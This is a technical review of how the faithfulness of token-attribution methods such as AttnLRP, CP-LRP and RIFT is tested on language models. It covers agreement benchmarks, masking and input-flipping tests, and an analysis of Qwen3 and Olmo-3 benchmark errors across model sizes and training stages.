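Heat maps and attribution graphs use the same propagation rules, and many different maps can add up to the same logit difference. Checking whether a map is faithful therefore requires evidence from outside the method. Nobody knows the correct token scores for a real prompt, so researchers test the scores indirectly. They check whether the scores pick out the decisive word in sentences where grammar or earlier experiments identify it, or they mask, remove or replace words and see how the output changes. A method can score well on any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

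### Finding the subject of a verb

In "The letters from the minister", the next verb should be "are", not "is", because it must agree with "letters" rather than the closer noun, "minister". Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of such sentences from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, and used a parser to find the subject. Removing unsuitable cases left about 28,500 sentences for each model. GPT-2 and Llama receive only the words before the verb, 11 tokens on average, and the subject is usually a single token.

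The explained quantity was the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form, so this is a direct test of contrastive attribution. The models chose the right form in 92% to 97% of sentences, and only those sentences counted. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. CP-LRP is the variant that the paper calls simply LRP:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
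|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A high score here is good evidence that a method can find a decisive word. Always choosing the plural would give the right verb in only 67% of the sentences, so the models must use the subject much of the time. Gradient times input fails to detect this use of the subject on GPT-2 Small, where it does no better than random scores. Both LRP variants do far better than chance on every model.

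The best method depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The marker at the start of the text may be part of the reason. ALTI-Logit gives this marker high relevance in Llama's heat maps, while GPT-2's inputs seem to have no such marker (the shortest has two tokens, compared with three for Llama). CP-LRP shows a similar pattern on Llama-3.2-1B. Its mean reciprocal rank is 0.53, so the subject ranked first in at most 38% of sentences and second in at least 31%. With AttnLRP, the subject ranked first in at least about two thirds of sentences.

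A method may rank the subject first yet put most of its positive relevance on other tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed 39% of the positive relevance on the subject, against 13% for random scores. The remaining 61% may still be faithful, because words such as "these" or "many" also indicate grammatical number, though the benchmark counts relevance on them as a mistake. A model may also get a plural sentence right because it is biased towards plurals, and a low score for the subject would then be faithful.

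One of the four measures failed altogether. It required a positive score for the subject and a negative or zero score for every other token. Random scores achieved 0.50, and both LRP variants did worse. The gradient norm is never negative, so its results (0.04 on BERT and 0.15 on GPT-2) are little more than the proportion of tokens that belong to the subject.

Annotation errors can also make a method look less accurate than it is. Ferrando and colleagues earlier marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small. With corrected annotations, Arras and colleagues found 0.81.

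The benchmark's main limitation for error analysis is that it includes only correct predictions. As with the BLiMP sentences, grammar can't show which word a wrong choice depended on.

### A mechanism already known from interventions

Researchers have already used interventions to find part of the mechanism GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences with a repeated name. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice", and the second "Bob" triggers the attention heads that suppress the repeated name. A faithful attribution map for predicting "Bob" rather than "Alice" should therefore give the second "Bob" much less credit than a name normally gets when the model predicts that same name.

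Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts, using control sentences with three different names to measure the normal amount. Let $c$ be the credit that the third name in the control receives for predicting itself, $b$ the credit it receives for an unrelated name, and $s$ the credit that the second "Bob" receives for "Bob". The suppression index, written here in terms of these three amounts, is

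$$E = \frac{c - s}{c - b}.$$

An index of 0 means that the map shows no suppression. At 1, the second "Bob" gets no more credit than its position would earn for any other name. The credits below are percentages of a prompt's total positive credit:

| Method | $c$ | $b$ | $s$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

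We would expect this gap between the two LRP variants from their rules, because the suppression works through queries and CP-LRP gives queries no relevance. CP-LRP probably still registers some suppression because it uses the actual attention weights, and the copying heads attend less to the second "Bob".

This supports AttnLRP's treatment of queries more specifically than a general ranking of methods could, though the evidence comes from one small model and one sentence pattern. Chen and colleagues caution that no one knows the correct value of $E$, so UNPACK's higher index doesn't show that it is more faithful.

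### Masking tokens until the error disappears

Real errors have no answer key, but a researcher can test whether the tokens with the highest scores kept the error in place. Tan and colleagues did this for 60 randomly selected failures from their four benchmarks. They masked tokens in order of attribution score until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Mean number of masked tokens | Errors that lost first place |
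|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The LRP variants found influential tokens faster than the gradient did. Tan and colleagues call the difference between 1.7 and 2.0 marginal and report no measure of its uncertainty. They say the two variants were also close in the original AttnLRP tests, but AttnLRP did clearly better on LLaMa 2 in those tests.

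The paper counts it as a "fix" when the unwanted token loses first place, which is too generous. In the Japan itinerary, masking a word could move the comma to second place, behind a token that combines a comma with a quotation mark. The test would count this as a success even though the model still broke the rule. Recording the new logit difference between the comma and " and" would have been more informative, because the map explains that difference.

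The comparison also lacks a random baseline. Tan and colleagues accepted errors with any logit difference above 1, so masking almost any word might have overturned some of them. A baseline would matter most for short prompts. Two tokens are a noticeable part of a 54-token IFEval prompt, but masking two random tokens in a 12,000-token GAIA2 prompt would rarely change anything, so finding two that do is a much stronger result. The published average combines short and long prompts.

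A second useful baseline would mask the last few tokens before the error. Masking "halls" removes the noun that a comma could follow, so the model's first choice may change regardless of the role the rest of the prompt played. A method that simply favoured recent tokens could therefore do well.

Tan and colleagues suggest that users could use the result to find the words in a prompt that drive an error and rewrite them. The masking test supports this only in part. The most influential tokens may be ones like "In" or "halls" from the model's own unfinished answer, which a user can't edit in advance. Rewriting a word also has a different effect from masking it.

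### Sharp maps and correct maps

The same comparison measured how concentrated the scores were. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every token has the same amount of relevance and approaches 1 if a single token has all of it. With the sizes of the scores in ascending order, $r_1 \le \dots \le r_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i - n - 1)\, r_i}{n \sum_i r_i}.$$

The mean Gini coefficient was 0.73 for AttnLRP, 0.71 for CP-LRP and 0.68 for the gradient. The ten highest-scoring ordinary tokens held 52%, 51% and 44% of the relevance, respectively. Tan and colleagues describe AttnLRP's signal as sharper and more stable from case to case. It was only slightly sharper than CP-LRP's, and it was more stable than CP-LRP's but not the gradient's. The standard deviation of the Gini coefficient was 0.066 for AttnLRP, 0.105 for CP-LRP and 0.063 for the gradient.

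Concentration is a different property from faithfulness. A method that always gave all the relevance to the last token would produce a Gini coefficient of 0.98 on a 54-token prompt and explain nothing. Squaring the scores can also make a map sharper without adding information. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a coefficient of 0.25, and their squares have a coefficient of 0.42. The order stays the same, so the masking test would give the same result for both maps. A faithful map can also be diffuse if the model used every word of a long instruction.

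The agreement benchmark is a better test here because it measures how much positive relevance falls on a known word. AttnLRP's maps for Llama looked sparser than ALTI-Logit's, and in this case they were also more accurate, placing more of the positive relevance on the subject (39% against 29% for the 1B model).

Judging faithfulness from individual maps is riskier. For the comma in the Japan itinerary, Tan and colleagues report that the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP variants gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". They take this as a sign that LRP is more faithful. But elsewhere they explain the same error by the model's failure to give "commas" negative relevance. If the model largely ignored the ban, a faithful map shouldn't give it much weight. The example supports only the weaker claim that the LRP maps match what a reader would look for.

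### Removing every token in order

Masking tokens until an error disappears tests only the top of the ranking. Input flipping, the main test in the original AttnLRP experiments, tests the whole ranking by removing every token, once from highest score to lowest and once in reverse. Plotting the model's output during each pass gives two curves. Both start with the full prompt and end with every token removed, so the area between them depends only on the order of removal.

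Chen and colleagues ran this test with GPT-2 Small on 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text. They removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero and tracked the target's probability. Besides UNPACK and the two LRP variants, they tested Information Flow Routes, which follows the size of contributions backward through the residual stream:

| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
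|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

All four methods give real information about which tokens matter. The test can also detect a faulty method. When Chen and colleagues switched off UNPACK's limit on the growth of credit, UNPACK's share of positive areas fell to 53% on a smaller set of 15 prompts. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP, as it did in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, but worse than the other two methods.

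Information Flow Routes comes within 0.001 of the best result, even though its scores are never negative and don't depend on the target. It would produce the same map for the comma as for " and". Input flipping therefore mostly rewards finding tokens that matter to the prediction in general. A good score doesn't show that a map can separate the evidence for one candidate from the evidence for another, which is the purpose of contrastive attribution. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a token scored −0.9 is three times as important as one scored −0.3.

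The choice of target also affects the test. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences in which the model's top prediction was a word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as context is removed. The comma in the Japan itinerary is one such target. Removing the words that supported it could make it more probable, and a faithful map would then fail the test.

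The choice of quantity to explain had an even larger effect. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and most of that value is an offset shared by all tokens. When AttnLRP explained the raw logit, it mainly distributed this offset. The scores had a negative sum in 99.5% of sentences, and the area was positive in only 6%. Subtracting the average logit, with the same propagation rules, raised the share of positive areas to the 99% in the table. This result is consistent with the algebra of single logits.

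Matryoshka Attribution's lead over AttnLRP doesn't carry over to token scores, because that comparison ranked components inside the model.

### Prompts unlike anything in training

These removal tests can give the model inputs unlike its training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the word is missing.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange these inputs are. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for a classification task and one tuned to follow instructions in general. For each version, they calculated how improbable it found 200 original texts and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. They then replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens in short film reviews, following the rankings of three attribution methods, and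 counted how many of the altered reviews exceeded the threshold:

| Change to the high-ranking tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced by a marker for unknown words | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Replaced by a mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Attention to them blocked | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

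For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every masked review was unusual. Tan and colleagues also studied models that follow general instructions, so their masking test probably has the same problem. The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh see them as a sign that such models tolerate altered inputs, but they also note that fine-tuning weakens a model's knowledge of ordinary language. A model that can no longer detect odd text would produce the same numbers. The models in You and colleagues' comparison with leave-one-out, which blocked attention to each token, were also fine-tuned classifiers.

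The proposed remedy is to rewrite the important words so that the text stays natural. A second language model, the editor, learns to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. The test then has four steps:

1. The classifier labels a text, and an attribution method explains why it chose that label over the runner-up.
2. The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. The editor receives the masked text with the runner-up label and fills the gaps.
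4. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, the test masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

A method counts as more faithful when the editor needs fewer tokens to change the label. On short film reviews with the fine-tuned model, the editor needed 32% to 35% of the tokens using the gradient norm and 44% to 46% using random scores, depending on the editor. With the instruction-tuned model, the gap was much smaller, at 40% to 42% for the gradient norm and 44% to 45% for random scores. On news articles with four possible topics, no method consistently beat random scores for that model. Texts that never changed label counted as 50%, which shrinks the measured differences between methods.

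Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which fits a simple linear model to many altered versions of the input, did about as well as random scores on the film reviews with the fine-tuned model. This may be weak evidence about the methods themselves. The study scaled each label's map to length 1 before subtracting one from the other, so the result no longer explained the difference between the two outputs. It also used only five steps along the path for integrated gradients.

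The rankings agreed well across three editors, but for the instruction-tuned model they agreed much less across deletion, masking and blocked attention. The consistency across editors is an advantage, but an editor brings its own bias. It can turn "a clear sense of purpose" into a negative phrase by putting "no" or "little" in a suitable gap. A method can therefore succeed by choosing positions where a new word would reverse the verdict, even if the original word there contributed little. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

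They didn't test LRP, and they used only classification tasks. Applying the idea to the itinerary would require an editor that rewrites a few words of the prompt so that " and" becomes more likely than the comma, which is harder than changing the tone of a film review.

### Comparing scores with the effect of a replacement

Another test is to replace a single word with a similar one and measure how much the output changes, rather than whether it flips. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) did this in *RIFT* with three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, none larger than 4 billion parameters. Most prompts contained records such as "river: M" among other text, and the model had to give the letter for a particular key. The rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset.

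In each prompt, the study selected 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind, such as a letter with another letter. On the record prompts, it measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's logit and a contrast letter's logit. On SQuAD, it measured the change in the answer's log-probability. The average absolute change over the two replacements served as the token's true influence. The study then calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the attribution scores.

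RIFT, the method the paper proposes, uses only the attention weights from the forward pass. It treats the network as a set of routes from each token to the answer position. Moving from one position to another adds $2/\bar{a}$ to a route's length, where $\bar{a}$ is the attention weight between them, averaged over all heads in the layer. A weight of 0.5 adds 4, and a weight of 0.01 adds 200. Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer. A token's score is 1 divided by the length of its shortest route to the answer position in the last layer.

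The scores had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured influence across nine sets of prompts. The measurements themselves are noisy, since the results of two different replacements of the same token had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63 with the results of a single replacement, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between two replacements. Jin and colleagues estimate that a perfect method could reach 0.86 to 0.91 against the average of two replacements, so there is room for improvement.

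Jin and colleagues fixed the code, the sample sizes and the decision rule before measuring the effects on 576 new prompts. RIFT beat three standard scores in all 27 planned comparisons. These were the token's distance from the answer and two methods that add up attention over many routes. One of those methods, attention flow, ranked the Qwen3 tokens exactly in order of position, from first to last, in 383 of 384 prompts, whatever the words were.

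Much of RIFT's correlation, however, comes from the easy task of telling tokens in the relevant records from the rest. On the record prompts, a simple label marking which tokens belong to those records would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among tokens outside those records, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33, although the measurements there were much noisier. The study also selected the 12 tokens so that relevant ones were more common than in the prompt as a whole.

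RIFT can't replace contrastive attribution because it never uses the answer. Like Information Flow Routes, it would give the same map for every pair, including the comma against " and". It also has no negative scores, so it can't mark an instruction that the model overrode. Its correlation with the signed effect of a replacement was lower, at 0.29 to 0.47.

Jin and colleagues didn't test LRP. The closest method they tested, gradient times input, reached 0.18 to 0.33 on the record prompts, but it has known failures at attention and normalisation layers, so its results are a poor guide to LRP's. Their procedure would suit contrastive LRP well, particularly with signed changes as the reference. A test for error analysis would also need prompts that the model gets wrong, whereas they counted only correctly answered questions on SQuAD, and the models answered 86% to 97% of the record prompts correctly.

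## What token scores showed about benchmark errors

Many tests of faithfulness use predictions that the model got right. In their main study, Tan and colleagues applied contrastive AttnLRP to wrong answers from four standard benchmarks, to find out whether the scores help explain errors that nobody had constructed for the purpose. They kept only errors that came down to a choice between two tokens, which removed about four out of five:

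| Benchmark | Task | Model that made the errors | Errors collected | Share kept | Errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 55 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 51 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 37 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 53 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and totals 196 of 926 errors. Tan and colleagues ran all of EvalPlus and random samples of the other three benchmarks. They switched off thinking mode, in which Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before answering, on every benchmark except GAIA2. This reasoning can include mistakes that are later corrected, which makes it hard to tell where an error began.

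### Finding the first wrong token

The target is the earliest token at which the answer leaves a correct course. Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each received the prompt and the answer with every token numbered, and named the first wrong token. For GAIA2, the instructions asked for the first token that committed the agent to a course on which it could no longer do what the user wanted, such as the start of a wrong tool's name. Human annotators then checked the cases in which at least two of the four models agreed:

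| Benchmark | Two models named the same token | Two models within three tokens | Within three tokens, approved by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 74.3% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| MATH | 56.0% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| EvalPlus | 57.4% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

Chance agreement would be between 1% and 8%, so the models' choices clearly had something in common. But agreement between two out of four models is a weak requirement, and three tokens is a large distance for this method. In the Japan itinerary, Qwen3-0.6B was choosing " thy" three tokens before the comma, and a map of that choice would not explain the comma. The human check therefore matters. Even when two models had named exactly the same token, the annotators approved only 80.0% of the cases on EvalPlus and 78.6% on MATH. Tan and colleagues give no agreement figures for GAIA2, which has by far the longest prompts.

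### Finding a token that would have saved the answer

Tan and colleagues chose the contrast token from the model's ten most likely tokens at the target's position, taking the highest-ranked one that would correct the answer. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model. According to the main text, the model must actually return to a correct course when the contrast token replaces the target. The appendix gives a looser criterion, under which the token need only "plausibly" lead to a better continuation and, as a last resort, annotators can think of one themselves.

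The difference matters for the comma example. Writing " and" after "halls" avoids one comma, but the answer follows the user's instruction only if the model then finishes the itinerary without writing another. The case shows that Qwen3-0.6B was able to do this on the strict reading, but only that it could have delayed the mistake on the loose one.

The selection favours errors in which changing one token would have led to a better answer. It tends to exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, which no single token can fix, and errors that build up over several steps, which the paper leaves for future work. The findings therefore apply to about a fifth of the failures, or two fifths on MATH. An appendix reports that the heat map was enough to explain 34 (60%) of 57 selected errors from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. If the same rate held for all 196 selected errors, heat maps would have explained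 about 13% of the 926 failures.

The selection of errors also affects which explanations the analysis can find. A model that recovers after one substitution must have been able to follow the instruction, so it is natural to say that it gave the instruction too little weight. Errors by a model that couldn't follow the instruction at all would need a different description, but the selection excludes most of them.

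Tan and colleagues say that they excluded errors mainly because they had no valid contrast token. This holds for IFEval (67.3% of errors) and GAIA2 (68%). On EvalPlus, however, they excluded more errors because they could not identify a target (43.3%) than because they could not find a contrast (36.8%). The breakdown also does not match the survival rates. For IFEval, the exclusions add up to 86.5%, which leaves 13.5%, but the survival rate is given as 20.8%. The IFEval percentages fit a sample of 52 errors exactly (9, 35 and 1 excluded, 7 left), so they may come from a smaller batch than the 265 in the main table.

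The study's other results also rest on different samples:

| Result | Errors behind it |
|---|---|
| Explained or not, and error patterns | All selected errors, 196 according to the percentages |
| Annotator agreement before calibration | 56 for outcomes and 35 for patterns, none from GAIA2 |
| Annotator agreement after calibration | 34 for outcomes and 24 for patterns, all from EvalPlus |
| Effect of thinking mode | 21 from IFEval |
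| Masking test | 60 from all four benchmarks |
| Relevance at the last position, layer by layer | 57, none from GAIA2 |
| Larger Qwen3 models | Errors of Qwen3-0.6B on IFEval |
| Training checkpoints | Errors of an early Olmo-3 checkpoint on IFEval |

### What the heat maps explained

Two annotators sorted each selected error by whether its cause was visible in the heat map, only in the attribution graph, or in neither. When they found a cause, they also recorded whether the model had given too little weight to relevant tokens, too much to irrelevant ones, or both.

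The heat map was enough to explain most errors on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many MATH errors remained unexplained even with the graph. The first round of the agreement study gives a rough measure of this difference, since only errors with a visible cause received a pattern: 18 of 21 on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH.

In one of the MATH errors, Qwen3-0.6B had written that $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and preferred "0" to "1" as the next digit, although the correct value is about 1.415. Both candidates depend on the same numbers in the context, and the choice between them depends on a calculation inside the model. A heat map can highlight "1.0175" and "20", but the reader already knows that these matter. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining such errors will require tracing individual neurons.

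The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens. The paper's example is a forbidden comma. In the map for Qwen3-0.6B, "commas" has no negative score, so the only word that names the forbidden character doesn't count against it. In the map for Qwen3-4B, for the same text and two tokens, "commas" has a clearly negative score.

The example of too much weight on an irrelevant token comes from EvalPlus. The prompt asks for a function `generate_integers(a, b)` that returns the even digits between two numbers, and it includes three examples:

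- for 2 and 8, the result is [2, 4, 6, 8]
- for 8 and 2, it is the same list
- for 10 and 14, it is empty

Qwen3-0.6B continues `for num in range` with "(a", where "(min" would have been better. A loop that starts at `a` and counts upwards finds nothing when `a` is 8 and `b` is 2, so the function fails on the second example. The heat map gives a high score to "(a" in the function's first line, which suggests the model copied it from there. In Qwen3-8B, the same token contributes much less.

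The label is open to dispute here. A correct loop also needs `a`, as in `range(min(a, b), ...)`, so the token is relevant to the task. The evidence for "(min" is the second example, so an annotator could just as well have recorded too little weight on "(8, 2)". The contrast token also fixes the function only if the model adds a check for single digits. Without that check, a loop from the smaller number to the larger one that keeps even values would return 10, 12 and 14 for the third example, where the answer should be an empty list.

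A single map doesn't show whether a token has too little weight. Suppose "commas" scores 0 and all the other words together score 1.5. We could say that "commas" should have scored −2 or that the other words should have scored less, and the scores give no reason to prefer either description. Every selected error also has a logit difference above 1, so any tokens that opposed the error must have been outweighed. Without a standard for how much weight would have been enough, saying that relevant tokens had too little weight comes close to restating that the model made a mistake.

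Both examples use a larger model as the standard because it gives "commas" or "(a" a more suitable score. The comparison is sensible, but it assumes that the larger model produced the better output for the right reasons. Tan and colleagues set out to show this in the next part of their study.

They also state that a model can give too little weight to relevant tokens without giving too much to irrelevant ones, because AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance. The conclusion is right, but it would hold even if AttnLRP did conserve relevance. If "commas" scored −2.5 in the larger model and the other words still added up to 1.5, the total would be −1.0. Only the score of "commas" would differ between the two models, and both maps could conserve relevance perfectly.

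Tan and colleagues ran the main analysis with thinking mode off, then repeated it with thinking mode on for the 21 selected IFEval errors. The labels stayed the same in 16 of them. One run never ended, and in the other four the model took a different route, which led to a different pair of tokens. Too little weight on relevant tokens was the only pattern in 70% of the errors without thinking and 58% with it. The check supports the main result for IFEval, but it covers only errors the model had already made without thinking, so it can't show which new errors thinking introduces.

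### How well the annotators agreed

The labels depend on two people's reading of coloured text. At first these readings differed a great deal, and the two annotators discussed their definitions before a second round:

| | Benchmark | Errors | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, before discussion | IFEval | 21 | 71.4% | 50–86% |
| | MATH | 16 | 50.0% | 28–72% |
| | EvalPlus | 19 | 47.4% | 27–68% |
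| Outcome, after discussion | EvalPlus | 34 | 88.2% | 73–95% |
| Pattern, before discussion | IFEval | 18 | 38.9% | 20–61% |
| | MATH | 5 | 40.0% | 12–77% |
| | EvalPlus | 12 | 58.3% | 32–81% |
| Pattern, after discussion | EvalPlus | 24 | 83.3% | 64–93% |

An agreement of 38.9% on three labels is very low. Two people labeling at random, in the proportions the paper reports for IFEval without thinking mode (70%, 5% and 25%), would agree about 56% of the time. The later figures are much better, but they come only from EvalPlus. The 19 errors in the first round and the 34 in the second add up to the 53 EvalPlus errors that survived selection, so the second round probably used new errors, as a fair test should. Nobody measured agreement again on IFEval, where the annotators had disagreed most about patterns, and there are no figures for GAIA2.

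High agreement also shows only that two people had learned to apply the same definitions, not that the definitions identify real causes. Outsiders would find this hard to check because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the study's code repository, contains the analysis tools but no data, traces or prompts. Because the models always chose their most likely token, another team could regenerate many of the answers, but it would have to find the token pairs and label the maps again.

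### Ignored by the model or missed by the method

Tan and colleagues read the missing negative score for "commas" as a fact about Qwen3-0.6B. It could also be a fact about AttnLRP. Deleting the ban from the prompt and measuring the logit difference again would help to tell the two apart. Here are two invented results:

| | With the ban | Without the ban | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignored the ban | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
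| Model used the ban, but other words outweighed it | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |

A score near zero would be right in the first case but badly wrong in the second. The fixes would also differ. In the first case, someone might move the ban to a more prominent place or train the model on more instructions of this kind, while in the second it would make more sense to look for whatever made the model favour a comma so strongly.

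The second possibility is worth taking seriously because AttnLRP can miss an instruction that works by suppressing neurons. It can also miss one that works by shifting attention away from other words, because of the softmax rule that You and colleagues criticise. AttnLRP may also assign the ban's influence to "not" or "allowed" instead of "commas", so the score of the whole instruction is a better measure than the score of one word.

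In the map for Qwen3-4B, however, "commas" has a clearly negative score, so AttnLRP can detect the effect of this ban in at least one model of the same family. That makes it more likely that the smaller model neglected the word, but it doesn't prove it, because the two models may process the ban differently.

The masking test doesn't check the most common diagnosis, which is that relevant tokens scored too low. It masked the tokens with the highest scores, which supported the error. A better test of that diagnosis would remove the relevant tokens with low scores.

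Prompt length is another reason to doubt the token scores on GAIA2. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stress-tests seven attribution methods using the task of finding a small piece of information in a long text. It also proposes a new method and reports that the method works on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. The average GAIA2 prompt is longer than that. A low score for one instruction among 12,000 tokens is weak evidence until someone removes the instruction and checks the result.

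### The same errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues next tested the 1.7B and 4B models on the IFEval errors of Qwen3-0.6B. They gave each model the same prompt and unfinished answer and compared the same two tokens. The logit difference usually fell, and in most cases it became negative, meaning the larger model gave the contrast token a higher logit, though some errors remained.

This result is too narrow to show that larger models correct the error, because the 4B model was continuing a sentence begun by the 0.6B model, which the 4B model might never have written itself. The negative difference between the comma and " and" also shows only which of the two scored higher, and a third token may have scored higher than both.

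A larger problem is that the errors were chosen because the smallest model got them wrong by a clear margin. Any other model would tend to do better on them, even one that was no better overall. Suppose two equally good models have logit differences with the same average $\mu$ and the same spread over all comparable choices, including those they get right. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models. If the selected errors average $\bar{d}_1$ in the first model, a linear relationship gives an expected average in the second of

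$$\bar{d}_2 = \mu + \rho\,(\bar{d}_1 - \mu).$$

If scores average −2 overall and 3 on the selected errors, a second model whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's would average 1 on those errors. With a correlation of 0.3 it would average −0.5, so regression to the mean would make a typical error look corrected even though the second model is no better than the first. Larger Qwen3 models may well follow instructions better, but this comparison can't show by how much. Reversing it, by testing the 0.6B model on the 4B model's errors, would show how much of the drop comes from selection.

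### Where the relevance moved

Tan and colleagues' larger aim was to find out whether the bigger models improved for the right reasons. They divided each input into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the query (the rest of the task) and the answer so far, and added up the normalised scores in each part. The total became more negative from the 0.6B model to the 1.7B and 4B models. The instruction's score was non-negative in the smallest model and clearly negative in the larger two, and the scores for the query and the answer also fell. In corrected cases all three parts had negative scores, while in uncorrected cases the distribution hardly changed with model size. Tan and colleagues conclude that scaling brings "genuine improvements".

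The fall in the total adds little to the logit differences. The scores are shares of the logit difference, so when the difference turns negative, their sum will usually turn negative as well. AttnLRP loses some relevance on the way and the display leaves out special tokens, so the link isn't exact, but a corrected error with a strongly positive total would be surprising. What the scores can add is where the change took place. In these invented numbers, two larger models reach the same total in different ways:

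| Part of the input | Small model | Larger model A | Larger model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Query | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Answer so far | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In model A, the ban accounts for most of the change. In model B, everything has shifted a little, which could happen if the model simply used fewer commas than its smaller relative. The published result is partly consistent with both, since the change of sign in the instruction fits A and the negative scores in all three parts fit B. The change of sign is the best evidence in this part of the study.

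Tan and colleagues interpret the query's negative scores as greater attention to the task. That is plausible when the query contains information about the right answer. But in the itinerary, words such as "trip" and "Japan" give no reason to avoid commas, so it is hard to see why understanding the task better would make them count against the comma. The maps are also hard to compare because each has its own scale, so a part can appear to grow only because the largest score shrank.

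Removing the ban from the prompt would be a more convincing test, but the paper doesn't report one. If the 4B model prefers " and" with the ban and a comma without it, the ban is responsible for the correction. If it prefers " and" either way, the model has improved on this item without following the instruction any better.

Tan and colleagues also say that relevance at the last position shifts towards negative values as models grow. In their example, the number theory problem with the mismatched totals, the listed total falls from 0.693 for the 0.6B model to −1.288 for the 1.7B model. But it is positive again for 4B and close to zero for 8B (−0.036), so even the example they chose doesn't show a steady trend.

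### The same errors during training

Tan and colleagues studied training in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' intermediate versions and training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the three stages that followed pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewarded answers that a program could check.

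Tan and colleagues collected IFEval errors from step 1,000 of SFT and followed them through to the end of RLVR. The average logit difference fell steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mainly for the query and the answer so far. The instruction's score fell more evenly. DPO made all three scores more negative, and RLVR changed them only modestly.

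Regression to the mean should appear in the first of these drops, because step 2,000 is the first version after the one that supplied the errors. Tan and colleagues take this drop as a sign that early SFT made the model more attentive to the meaning of the task. Some of the drop may reflect learning, but an equally good version with slightly different weights would also have got some of these items right. The later drop is harder to explain by regression to the mean.

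Tan and colleagues give two reasons for the small effect of RLVR. SFT came first and may have left few of these errors to correct, and SFT targets instruction following more directly, while RLVR mainly concerns reasoning in several steps. Ettinger and colleagues' data partly support this. About 16% of the prompts for SFT contained precise instructions, and the team kept only responses that passed an automatic check. But their RLVR data also targeted instruction following, and the benchmark results look quite different from the attribution scores:

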